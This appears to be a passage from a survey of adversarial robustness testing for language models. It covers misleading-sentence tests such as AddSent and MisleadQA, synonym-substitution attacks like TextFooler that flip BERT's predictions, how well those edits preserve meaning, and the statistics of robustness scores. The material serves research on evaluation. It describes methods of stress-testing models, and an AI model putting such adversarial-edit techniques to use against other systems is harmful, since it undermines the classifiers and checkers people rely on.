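AddSent's sentences also worked well against models other than the one they were chosen for, so they exposed a weakness that the models shared. AddAny's gibberish was less effective against other models. Word strings that reduced one model's F1 score to 7.6 left the other three with scores between 54 and 61.

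BERT reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2019) reports that a fine-tuned BERT had an F1 of 91.4 on SQuAD, 71.1 on AddOneSent and 61.0 on AddSent.

### Retraining on misleading sentences

A model that has never seen misleading sentences might only need training on them. To test this, Jia and Liang ran the first three steps of AddSent on the whole training set, leaving out the human corrections because of their cost. They trained BiDAF, one of the models they had tested, from scratch on the original and altered examples together, and trained another copy on the originals alone.

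| Test | F1 after ordinary training | F1 after training with misleading sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retrained model had nearly solved AddSent. AddSentMod is the same test, except that the misleading sentence comes at the beginning of the passage and the fake answers are different ("Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean"). Retraining raised the model's score on this version by only 4.9 points. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and avoid the usual fake answers, which is enough to pass AddSent but has little to do with reading. A high score on an altered test therefore means less if the model has trained on the same kind of alteration. One way to check for such shortcuts is to change details of the alteration that shouldn't matter.

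### Large language models and irrelevant statements

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart of AddSent. Each of its 959 multiple-choice questions asks for a fact about a particular time, place or thing, such as California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015. The misleading statement is true but concerns something else, such as the minimum wage a year later. The paper tests six LLMs with downloadable weights and 8 to 32 billion parameters, using questions that each model could answer without help.

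When the prompt also contained a statement of the correct answer, the models chose the misleading one in only 0.9% of cases. AddSent creates the same situation, but this test is easier because the prompt contains two short, explicit statements instead of a passage, and the models already knew the answers.

With the misleading statement alone, the six models chose the wrong answer it suggested 29.3% of the time. The rate was 72.8% for OLMo-2-13B and 16–26% for the other five. Failing to notice that the statement did not apply to the question explains only part of this. When Wang and colleagues asked about this in a separate request, models that correctly said the statement did not apply had still chosen the misleading answer 20.3% of the time.

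False statements did more damage. When the prompt contained both the correct statement and a copy with the wrong answer, the models chose the wrong answer in 21.0% of cases (38.1% if the false statement came first, 3.9% if it came second). But Jia and Liang's crowd workers would have rejected such a sentence, since it contradicts the correct answer. A reader with only the two statements couldn't tell which was true either, so this result is weak evidence of how well the models read.

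LLMs do much worse when they have to work out the answer instead of finding it in the text. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) added one irrelevant sentence to medical exam questions. The correct answer to one question was smudge cells, a finding in a blood sample. With an added sentence about the patient's aunt having a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers, Llama-3.1-8B answered "teardrop cells". When asked to reason step by step, the model described the parrot as a red herring but still used it as a clue.

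Nine open models lost 19–32 points on these questions, depending on the model and on whether the added sentence was about another person or used a medical term as a joke or metaphor. Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology checked 100 of the questions, and neither thought any added sentence changed the correct answer. However, much of the drop comes from how the sentences were selected. An LLM wrote up to eight sentences for each wrong option, and the researchers kept the one that pushed that LLM furthest towards a mistake. On MedDistractQA, an older test with the same two kinds of sentence, the nine models lost 7–13 points.

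In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) added an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, to each of 60 graduate microeconomics problems. Across 38 models, including many commercial ones, accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points from 58.7%. Every model did worse except Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy barely changed. The problems are not public, which keeps them out of training data but makes it harder for others to judge whether the passages are really irrelevant.

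The drop tends to grow as the added material becomes more plausible. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, report that Gemini 2.5 Pro's average over eleven datasets fell by 9.0% with a random document in the prompt, 19.6% with an unrelated chat history and 38.3% with a distractor that an LLM had written to suit the question. The effect of these written distractors varied widely between tasks. The score on competition mathematics fell from 87.7 to 83.2, while the score on MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several documents, fell from 84 to 33. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that might help a model, but some of the rest may have contradicted the correct answer, which could explain part of the drop on document questions.

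The number of irrelevant statements also matters. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated arithmetic word problems with 1 to 15 of them. On problems that take five steps, GPT-4.1 got every step right 26% of the time with one irrelevant statement and 2% with fifteen. The accuracy of its final answers fell less, since the step score gives no credit for a solution with any faulty step. Training a model on problems with many irrelevant statements helped, even on problems outside the range it had trained on. But the same program generated the statements for training and testing, so the experiment did not test, as AddSentMod did, whether the improvement holds when the distracting text is generated differently.

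### Whether reasoning helps

Akimitsu found no clear sign that working through a problem before answering protects a model from irrelevant text, although it gives the model a chance to identify the text as irrelevant. Accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the 17 models that reason by default and by 13.9 points for the five with no reasoning mode, a difference that could easily be chance. With only five models in the second group, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. The reasoning models were still more accurate with the irrelevant text (55.1%) than the others were without it (44.3%).

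Longer reasoning can even lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models something like "You have an apple and an orange", inserted as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time with little or no reasoning, but 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less, perhaps partly because it wrote less. The researchers report that the models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant numbers, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

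The effect depends on the test. The same study found that, however long they reasoned, models stayed accurate on ordinary arithmetic problems and on GSM-IC, a 2023 set of arithmetic problems that each include one irrelevant sentence.

### What an irrelevant sentence does inside a model

Even an added sentence that suggests no rival answer can weaken a model's support for the correct one. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, gave small open models the text "The capital of Germany is" and measured their support for "Berlin" as the next word. Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered that support, while "The capital of France is Paris" raised it, presumably because that sentence shows what kind of answer to give.

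The researchers traced part of the drop in accuracy to certain attention heads, the components that carry information from one word's position to another's. When the irrelevant sentence is present, these heads attend less to the question and so contribute less to the right answer. The model's information about Germany seems intact. Stopping about ten heads, 1% of the total, from reading the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on four other tasks and mostly preserved the benefit of helpful text.

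Hong and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. Switching off selected heads raised average accuracy on their medical questions from 40.8% to 58.8%. But when the added sentence pointed to the correct option, the same change lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 32.9%, because the models now avoided whatever the sentence suggested instead of ignoring it. This resembles BiDAF's avoidance of the usual fake answers, which was also discovered by changing a detail of the test. Blocking all attention to the sentence worked in both cases (64.4% and 65.0%), but it requires knowing which sentence to block. Their method, EXCISE, is designed to find that sentence automatically. It raised accuracy by 16.7–22.8 points on three models, but lowered it by 1.5–2.1 points on questions with nothing added.

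### Edits that should change a program

Overstability can also appear when an edit changes the task itself instead of adding text. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, took 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site whose problems are widely available online, and changed one important word at a time, such as "max" to "min". They then ran the programs that models wrote for the changed problems on the original problems' tests. A program that still passes has probably solved the old problem instead of the new one.

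The experiments produced 11,853 programs from six models. After changes such as replacing "max" with "min", only 54% of programs failed the old tests, and the other 46% still solved the original problem. These figures come from the three models without extended reasoning (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The paper's conclusion says that fewer than half adapt, which doesn't match the 54% result.

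The models seem to have relied heavily on the name of the function they had to write, which usually describes the original task. When the researchers replaced it with a neutral name, the share of programs that still passed the old tests fell from 46% to 34%. Even with most of the problem's text deleted, 85% of programs still passed with the original name, and 65% without it. Reasoning versions of the models, which the researchers tested only with the neutral name, were no better at responding to the changed word.

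The 54% is a rough measure that could overstate or understate adaptation. It could overstate it because a program that fails the old tests doesn't necessarily solve the new problem, and 8–15% of programs failed those tests before any edit. It could understate it because Claude Sonnet 4 chose the words to change, and some of its edits may have left the old solution correct. Where the function name still described the original task, the prompt also contradicted itself, and a programmer might reasonably have taken the changed word for a typo. New tests for each altered problem would resolve much of this uncertainty.

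## Whether the altered text still means the same

If an alteration changes the correct answer but the test keeps the old one, a model loses points for reading the new text correctly. Morris and colleagues quote a negative review that calls a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", and BERT then classified the review as positive with 99.8% confidence. The attack counts as a success, although it is no longer clear that the review is negative.

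Searches make this problem worse because they try edits until the prediction changes, and a good model should change its prediction when the meaning changes. With a better model, a larger share of the successful edits is likely to be invalid.

### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues sort the requirements for an altered text into four kinds. For each kind, they give a version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates the requirement.

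| Constraint | Requirement | Version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Most of the characters stay the same | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | The text does not look altered | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

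Not every use of altered text needs all four constraints. Someone who wants to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs correct grammar, but people who share illegal copies of a document don't care if it looks altered, as long as they can read it. For a test of reading, the constraint on meaning matters most.

Synonym attacks are supposed to meet all four requirements, but TextFooler often doesn't. It turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction", and "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

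### What judges thought of TextFooler and GeneticAttack

To find out how common such failures are, Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and had ten crowd workers judge each one. The workers saw the original and altered passages side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

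The researchers proposed that an attack's average rating should be at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. Many individual examples could still be acceptable despite these averages. The workers also often disagreed, with only about five of the ten choosing the most popular rating on a typical example.

To check grammar, the researchers used LanguageTool, a free checker based mainly on handwritten rules. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as using "a" or "an" with a plural noun. Across 3,115 examples, LanguageTool found that error 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions.

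Workers also guessed which reviews a computer had altered in a shuffled mix of original film reviews and TextFooler's versions. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They mistook 43% of the altered reviews for originals.

### What happens under stricter constraints

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which uses TextFooler's search with thresholds that match human judgement. They asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning and, based on the answers, required a word similarity of 0.9 instead of TextFooler's 0.5. With this limit in place, they had people rate passages at five levels of sentence similarity and chose 0.98. TextFooler uses a different sentence encoder, so its sentence threshold is not directly comparable. TFAdjusted also rejects any edit in which LanguageTool finds a new error.

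The table compares the two attacks on fine-tuned BERT models. Yelp is a dataset of business reviews. The researchers did not collect ratings for the two NLI datasets.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
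| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Removing the word threshold raised TFAdjusted's success rate on MR the most, from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold instead raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 11.6%.

BERT still failed on some harmless edits. Changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" switched BERT's prediction from negative to positive.

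Many of the examples lost in the fall from over 80% to under 20% were probably valid. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, object that thresholds set where people agree on average also exclude good substitutions with lower similarity scores. TFAdjusted's success rate therefore probably understates how often a valid substitution can fool BERT.

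Looser constraints also explain why TextFooler's published success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's. TextFooler required a word similarity of only 0.5, compared with 0.75 for GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches against BERT on MR under TextFooler's constraints, GeneticAttack's genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's greedy search 91.1%. Under TFAdjusted's constraints, the rates fell to 12.0% and 10.6%. Changing the constraints therefore made a difference of about 80 points, compared with at most four for changing the search.

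### Why earlier evaluations were more favourable

Jin and colleagues had reported much better results for TextFooler. Two judges compared altered sentences with the originals and rated each pair similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average was 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. On a five-point scale for grammar, the altered sentences scored only about 0.2 points below the originals.

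Part of the difference probably comes from the question people were asked. "A kid is running" and "a girl is running" are similar sentences, but they don't mean the same thing. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, whatever the sentences mean. Hauser and colleagues add that people who compare two long texts may skip the details, so a survey should show them the passages that changed.

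The effect of the wording alone is uncertain, because the studies also differed in other ways. The judges in the TextFooler paper were volunteers with a university-level education, not crowd workers, and the MR examples they saw had fooled an older network instead of BERT.

The evaluation of BERT-Attack by Li and colleagues is harder to interpret. Three judges gave the altered texts average scores for meaning of 3.9 on IMDB and 3.7 on MNLI. The originals scored only 0.2 higher, at 4.1 and 3.9, but they should have had perfect scores if the judges were comparing each text with its original. The judges may instead have rated how much sense each text made by itself, which wouldn't show whether the alterations had changed its meaning.

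Hauser and colleagues showed crowd workers a single substitution with a few words of context and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it preserved the fragment's meaning. A score of 4 was neutral and 5 meant "somewhat agree". TextFooler's substitutions averaged 3.47 and BERT-Attack's 2.55, and 24% of TextFooler's and 7% of BERT-Attack's scored above 5.

Context mattered most for PWWS, an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet. Its word pairs averaged 3.83 by themselves and 2.70 in context. WordNet lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that PWWS ignores these distinctions, which probably explains the drop. In "I highly recommend it", PWWS might replace "recommend" with "urge", which belongs to another sense of the word, instead of "commend", which has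 the right sense. Of 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in news items, 75% got a synonym of the wrong sense and 20% got one of the right sense.

An attack usually makes several substitutions, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if all of them are. Let v be the share of substitutions that are valid and s(i) the share of successful attacks that change i words. Then the share of successful attacks that are valid is approximately:

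Σ s(i) · vⁱ

If each substitution has a 24% chance of being valid, an attack that changes two words has about a 6% chance, and one that changes three has a 1.4% chance. By this calculation, about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve the meaning, and the share is even lower for the other three attacks in the study. The formula treats substitutions as independent, which they aren't. The researchers think this makes the estimate too high, because readers become less forgiving as changes accumulate. On the other hand, the standard is strict, since one doubtful word makes the whole text invalid.

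### How well automatic checks work

A search produces too many candidates for people to review, so attacks use automatic checks. Chiang and Lee tested the sentence encoder that TextFooler uses by replacing between one and ten words in news items with different kinds of substitute. Antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as synonyms did. Even with random common words, the score mostly stayed above 0.80, and attacks often set the minimum acceptable score at about 0.85 or lower. The encoder gives similar vectors to texts that share most of their words, so no minimum score separates good substitutions from bad ones.

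Word similarity measured with counter-fitted vectors is very good at rejecting antonyms, but another form of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", often scores higher than a true synonym. Substituting that form keeps most of the meaning but usually breaks the grammar.

The grammar checker LanguageTool often misses verbs in the wrong form. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to the wrong form. LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors per item. TFAdjusted's high threshold for word similarity favours other forms of the same word, and its grammar check, which uses LanguageTool, misses many of the resulting errors, so its reported rate of 0% new grammatical errors is too low.

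Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, also found that LanguageTool and people disagree. People reported grammatical errors in 38.9% of altered texts, while LanguageTool detected them in 17.7%. People are not a perfect standard for grammar either, since they reported fewer errors in texts with more altered words, while LanguageTool detected more.

Similarity scores are still somewhat informative. Hauser and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept a substitution when its word and sentence similarity were higher. Filtering by these scores can remove many of the worst candidates, but a search will keep any bad ones that pass the filter.

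### LLMs as judges

An LLM can check whether the answer has changed between the two versions, which a similarity score can't do, but there is little direct evidence of how reliably LLMs do this. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge in *Brittlebench*, with experts labelling a sample of the riskier edits, and report that 99.8% of judged cases kept all the crucial information. This figure is better evidence that the edits, which were mostly typos, paraphrases and formatting changes, preserved meaning than that the judge is reliable, because if nearly all edits are harmless, a judge that approves everything will nearly always be right.

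A better test would include edits that are known to be bad. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes such a test for LLMs that grade other models' responses. The test rewrites a response so that it clearly deserves a different verdict, and also paraphrases the original without changing its content. A reliable judge should change its verdict after the rewrite and keep it after the paraphrase. The same design would suit LLMs that check altered test texts.

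A judge may also do worse inside a search than on ordinary edits, because the search keeps edits that the judge wrongly approves. For example, Llama-3-70B approved message fragments for Dynamic Deceptor.

Some researchers instead rely on edits designed to preserve meaning. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a study of LLM judges that read noisy text, changes only spelling and punctuation and keeps the original labels without checking each altered text. Assuming that the labels still apply is reasonable for light typos, but much less so for synonym substitution.

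### Human labels

The most direct check is to have people do the task on the altered text. This tests whether the original label is still correct, but a label can stay correct even when the meaning has changed.

Dyrmishi and colleagues had 378 people classify short reviews from nine attacks as positive or negative. People gave the original label to 88.8% of unaltered reviews and 71.9% of altered ones. The results varied widely between attacks:

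| Attack | Reviews that kept their label, according to people |
|---|---|
| None (original reviews) | 88.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |

BAE and CLARE, which also use language models to propose words, did little better than chance. TextFooler's result was not significantly different from that of the original reviews, even though people rated how well it preserved meaning at only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4.

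An altered review can mean something rather different from the original and still be clearly favourable, and a model that classifies such a review as negative is wrong. This weakens the conclusion in the title of the paper by Hauser and colleagues. Most of TextFooler's examples may fail to preserve the meaning, but many of them still reveal errors in BERT's sentiment classification.

Changing a word is riskier in NLI, because the label can depend on a single word. If the premise mentions a kid in a red hat who is running, "a kid is running" must be true, but "a girl is running" only might be. Jin and colleagues give this as an example of TextFooler's errors. Their judges gave the original and altered sentences the same label 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. BERT-Attack did more damage, lowering human accuracy in Li and colleagues' evaluation from 91% to 85% on IMDB and from 90% to 70%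 on MNLI. Some of the apparent failures on MNLI therefore probably reflect flaws in the altered text rather than in the model.

Human labels can also be used to filter out altered examples. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark AdvGLUE, for which five crowd workers labelled each example that had passed an automatic filter. An example stayed only if at least four workers chose the original label. On a set of film reviews, TextFooler's success rate was 95% before filtering and 9% after.

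According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of examples from existing attacks change the meaning or mislead people, but the filtering results do not show this. About 60–80% of examples were removed before any crowd worker saw them, either because they didn't fool all three of the models used for filtering or because too many words had changed. Of the examples that workers checked, 30–40% failed because the workers disagreed and 20–30% because the label had changed, for a total of roughly 50–70%. That total may not be typical, since a text that fools three models is more likely than most altered texts to deserve a new label.

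Workers in this study agreed more on text altered with typos than on text altered with synonyms. On the film reviews, before filtering, their agreement was 0.50 for TextBugger, which misspells words, and 0.20 for TextFooler, which replaces them with synonyms, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Readers can usually work out the original word from a misspelling, but they can't from a synonym.

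### Why renaming needs a different check

A change can also preserve the meaning but alter the label. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore", which means the same but changes the label if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English. In reading comprehension, changes often alter the meaning but keep the label. Wang and colleagues class Jia and Liang's added sentences this way in their survey of robustness.

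Entity renaming changes the meaning too, but it still counts as label-preserving because the correct answer changes only as the new names require. Suppose a passage contains the sentence "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and the question is where Tesla moved in 1880. If Tesla becomes Moreno and Chicago becomes Denver throughout, the passage describes a different person and a different move, so a judge asked whether the original meaning survived should say no. But the question is now where Moreno moved, the answer is "Denver", and a reader can find it just as easily as before.

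A more useful check for renamed passages is therefore to give people the new passage and question, without the original, and see whether they find the expected answer. A similarity threshold or a question about preserved meaning would be the wrong check. People may not find the expected answer if the program missed a mention of the old name, or if two people now share a name.

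## How robustness scores are calculated and compared

A test with several valid versions of each question produces a grid of right and wrong answers, which researchers turn into a score in different ways. In a hypothetical test of four questions, the model answers each one in its original form and in five altered versions.

| Question | Original | Altered versions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
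| A | right | 5 of 5 |
| B | right | 4 of 5 |
| C | right | 2 of 5 |
| D | wrong | 3 of 5 |

The model scores 75% on the originals. Its robustness depends on the measure:

- The average score is the share of all altered versions that the model answers correctly, here 14 of 20, or 70%.
- The worst-case score is the share of questions that it answers correctly in every version. Only A qualifies, so the score is 25%.
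- The attack success rate leaves out D, which the model got wrong to begin with. Some altered version makes it fail on B and C but not on A, so the rate is two out of three, or 67%.
- The paired difference is the average over a question's altered versions minus its original score. The four differences are 0, −0.2, −0.6 and +0.6, and their mean is −0.05, a loss of 5 points.
- The ratio of error rates is 30% divided by 25%, or 1.2.

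A paper can therefore report the same answers as a loss of five points or as an attack that works two times out of three.

The average is useful for researchers who want to know how much a typical alteration lowers a model's score. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (Yan, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) renames the entities in each test set five times, with new random names each time, and reports the mean exact match. The argument for using the worst-case score is that users don't know which wording will work. Romanou and colleagues cite an argument by Cao and colleagues that the worst-case score gives a lower bound on a model's ability and is more informative than the average.

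The attack success rate is closely related to the worst-case score. If a model's original accuracy is a and the success rate is s, its accuracy under attack is a(1 − s). In the invented test, this gives 75% × 1/3, or 25%. As the number of versions grows, the success rate rises and the worst-case score falls.

### Chance errors

Worst-case scores treat one failure in five versions the same as five failures, so they are very sensitive to errors unrelated to the alteration. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on any version, independently of its other answers. Its average score is 90%, but its chance of being right on all five versions is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With ten versions it is 35%. The attack success rate with five versions would be 41%, even though the alterations have no effect.

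A reader who always fails the same tenth of the questions and never misses the others would score 90% on both measures. This reader is as sensitive to wording as the first reader but more consistent. Chance errors like the first reader's probably explain most of the points that people lost on AddSent.

LLMs make chance errors too, because they normally pick each word at random according to its probability. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes a model always pick the most probable word. But *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study in which the computing infrastructure made accuracy vary between runs even at temperature zero, with a standard deviation of up to nine points.

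*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives another reason not to change the temperature. Suppose a model takes a true/false test, and its chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, it always gets a question right if its chance was above a half and always gets it wrong if below. This removes the randomness within each question but raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, so the overall score is exactly as uncertain as it was from a single run at the original temperature. Averaging four runs per question at the original temperature would instead halve the variance of the overall score.

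A fair control for a worst-case score is to run the original wording as many times as there are altered versions. If a model answers 59% of the questions correctly in all five runs of the original, then a worst-case score of 59% across five altered versions is not evidence that the model is sensitive to the changes.

Romanou and colleagues use a milder kind of worst case. They group their perturbations by type and report the drop from the original benchmark score to the lowest-scoring perturbation in each group. Since these are scores on whole benchmarks, most chance errors average out, but picking the lowest still exaggerates the damage a little. Messing gives a formula for the mirror image of this problem, in which a developer tests K variants of a model and publishes only the best result:

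expected gain = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] · σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the score due to chance, and the Zs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected maximum of six draws is about 1.27. If σ is about one point, the worst of six harmless perturbations will appear to lower the score by about 1.3 points on average.

### Small gaps and error ratios

It is also hard to compare the drop in score between models. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tests LLMs on questions about Wikipedia extracts and about versions of those extracts with invented names and numbers. Two models on its leaderboard illustrate the problem.

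| Model | Original accuracy | Altered accuracy | Gap in points | Error rate | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 3.37 | 4.33% → 7.70% | 1.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.25% | 76.88% | 1.37 | 21.75% → 23.12% | 1.06 |

Llama has the smaller gap and the lower ratio, but it gets three times as many altered questions wrong as Claude. A model that guessed every answer would do even better on both measures, with a gap of about zero and a ratio of about one. Tighidet and colleagues therefore rank models by their accuracy on the altered questions and also report the gap and ratio.

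An overall gap can also be small because the average includes questions that the alteration hardly affects. Some MemoReason questions have the same answer in both versions, and others have no answer in the text. On reasoning questions whose answers change, Llama lost 6.6 points and Claude lost 7.8, so the two models differ much less on these questions.

The ratio of error rates shows that anyone correcting Claude's mistakes would have nearly twice as many to find after the change, which the gap of 3.37 points doesn't convey. But the same loss of accuracy raises the ratio more for an accurate model. A model that starts with 1% errors reaches a ratio of 2 by losing one percentage point of accuracy, while a model that starts with 50% errors would have to get every answer wrong.

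A few faulty questions can make a more accurate model look fragile when robustness is measured by the ratio of error rates after and before alteration. Suppose that 2% of the altered questions are broken, so nobody can answer them as expected, but the alteration is otherwise harmless. A model with 96% accuracy falls to 94.1%, a ratio of 1.48. A model with 78% accuracy falls to 76.4%, a ratio of 1.07. Checking that the altered questions are valid therefore becomes more important as models improve.

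### Splitting the variance

Gains and losses can cancel out in an average, as they do for questions C and D in the invented test. Romanou and colleagues measured how often answers flip by splitting the variance in correctness into a part due to item difficulty and a part due to wording.

Let Y(i, j) be 1 if the model answers version j of item i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Let p(i) be the share of item i's versions that it gets right, and p̄ the share it gets right overall. Each answer's distance from the overall average has two parts:

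Y(i, j) − p̄ = [p(i) − p̄] + [Y(i, j) − p(i)]

Now square both sides and average over all the answers. The product of the two parts drops out, because within each item the second part averages to zero. For a quantity that is always 0 or 1, the variance is p̄(1 − p̄), so the result is:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of [p(i) − p̄]² + average of p(i)[1 − p(i)]

The first term on the right is item difficulty: some items are easier than others however they are worded. The second is sensitivity to wording, which is zero if the model gets each item either right in every wording or wrong in every wording.

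Take two items with four versions each. The model gets one right in all four versions and the other in two.

| Item | p(i) | [p(i) − p̄]² | p(i)[1 − p(i)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Right in 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

The total variance is 0.0625 + 0.125 = 0.1875, which matches 0.75 × 0.25. Two thirds of it comes from wording, a share that Romanou and colleagues call the brittleness score. To give a model one score across several benchmarks, they add up each part of the variance over the benchmarks before dividing.

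A high share of variance from wording doesn't necessarily mean many errors. If a model gets 96 of 100 items right in all four versions and the other four right in three versions, it is 99% accurate, but 76% of its small variance comes from wording. Conversely, a model that gets the same half of the items wrong in every version has a brittleness score of zero.

### Why one run per version gives an upper bound

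In the two-item example, the model failed two versions of the second item. It might fail those two versions every time, which would show real sensitivity to wording. Or it might have a 50% chance of success on every version, in which case wording has no effect and the whole 0.125 is due to chance. One run per version isn't enough to distinguish these cases. With several runs, the same algebra splits the second term again, into differences between versions and differences between runs of the same version.

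Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so their wording component includes any random variation between runs, and they describe it as an upper bound on the effect of the perturbations. The amount of random variation depends on the model and the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) used repeated sampling and found that prompts explained only 4% of the variance in how much the models produced, while differences between runs of the same model explained 34%. With single runs, some of that 34% would have looked like an effect of the prompt.

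Having only a few versions per item causes an error in the opposite direction. An item can look unusually hard because the test happened to include its worst wordings, which inflates the difficulty component. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) corrects the equivalent problem with repeated runs by dividing the within-item part by the number of runs minus one, then moving that amount from the between-item part to the within-item part. For the four versions in the example, this moves 0.125/3, or about 0.042, and raises the share due to wording from 67% to 89%. The uncorrected share is therefore an upper bound only with respect to run-to-run luck.

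Shares of variance from different studies may also describe different things. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of a model's variance to wording, while Messing attributes 2.7% to prompts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. But Messing's figure is a share of the uncertainty in an average over 200 questions, where changes from right to wrong largely cancel changes from wrong to right. He also ran each setting eight times and used four ordinary prompts instead of typos and other noise. A fifth prompt omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off, and he excluded it. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts to 70%.

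### Resampling whole documents

Reading tests usually ask several questions about each passage. If a passage is hard, the model may fail all of them, so ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten questions about ten passages. The usual standard error, which measures how much a score would vary from one sample of questions to another, ignores this. Miller corrects it by adding a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

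SE² (clustered) = SE² (usual) + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j about the same passage. Here n is the number of questions, s_i is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. If questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. For Anthropic models on DROP, it grew from the usual 0.44 points to 1.34.

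Altering the text can make questions about the same document more dependent on each other, because a program that misses one mention of an old name can spoil them all. MemoReason has 12,000 altered question-and-answer pairs, but they come from only 100 documents, each with 12 questions in ten versions. Tighidet and colleagues therefore use a bootstrap over documents. This kind of bootstrap draws 100 documents at random, allowing repeats, along with all their questions and versions. It repeats this many times, calculating the gap each time, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the results for all 12 questions about a document always rose or fell together, this interval would be about 3.5 times as wide (√12) as one that treated the 1,200 questions as independent.

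What to resample depends on what the interval is supposed to cover. Romanou and colleagues resample their six benchmarks, which shows how much the averages depend on the choice of benchmarks, though six is a small number for this purpose. Rerunning a model on the same questions shows only how much its answers vary on those questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a particular benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark represents, and most claims about robustness are about that wider range.

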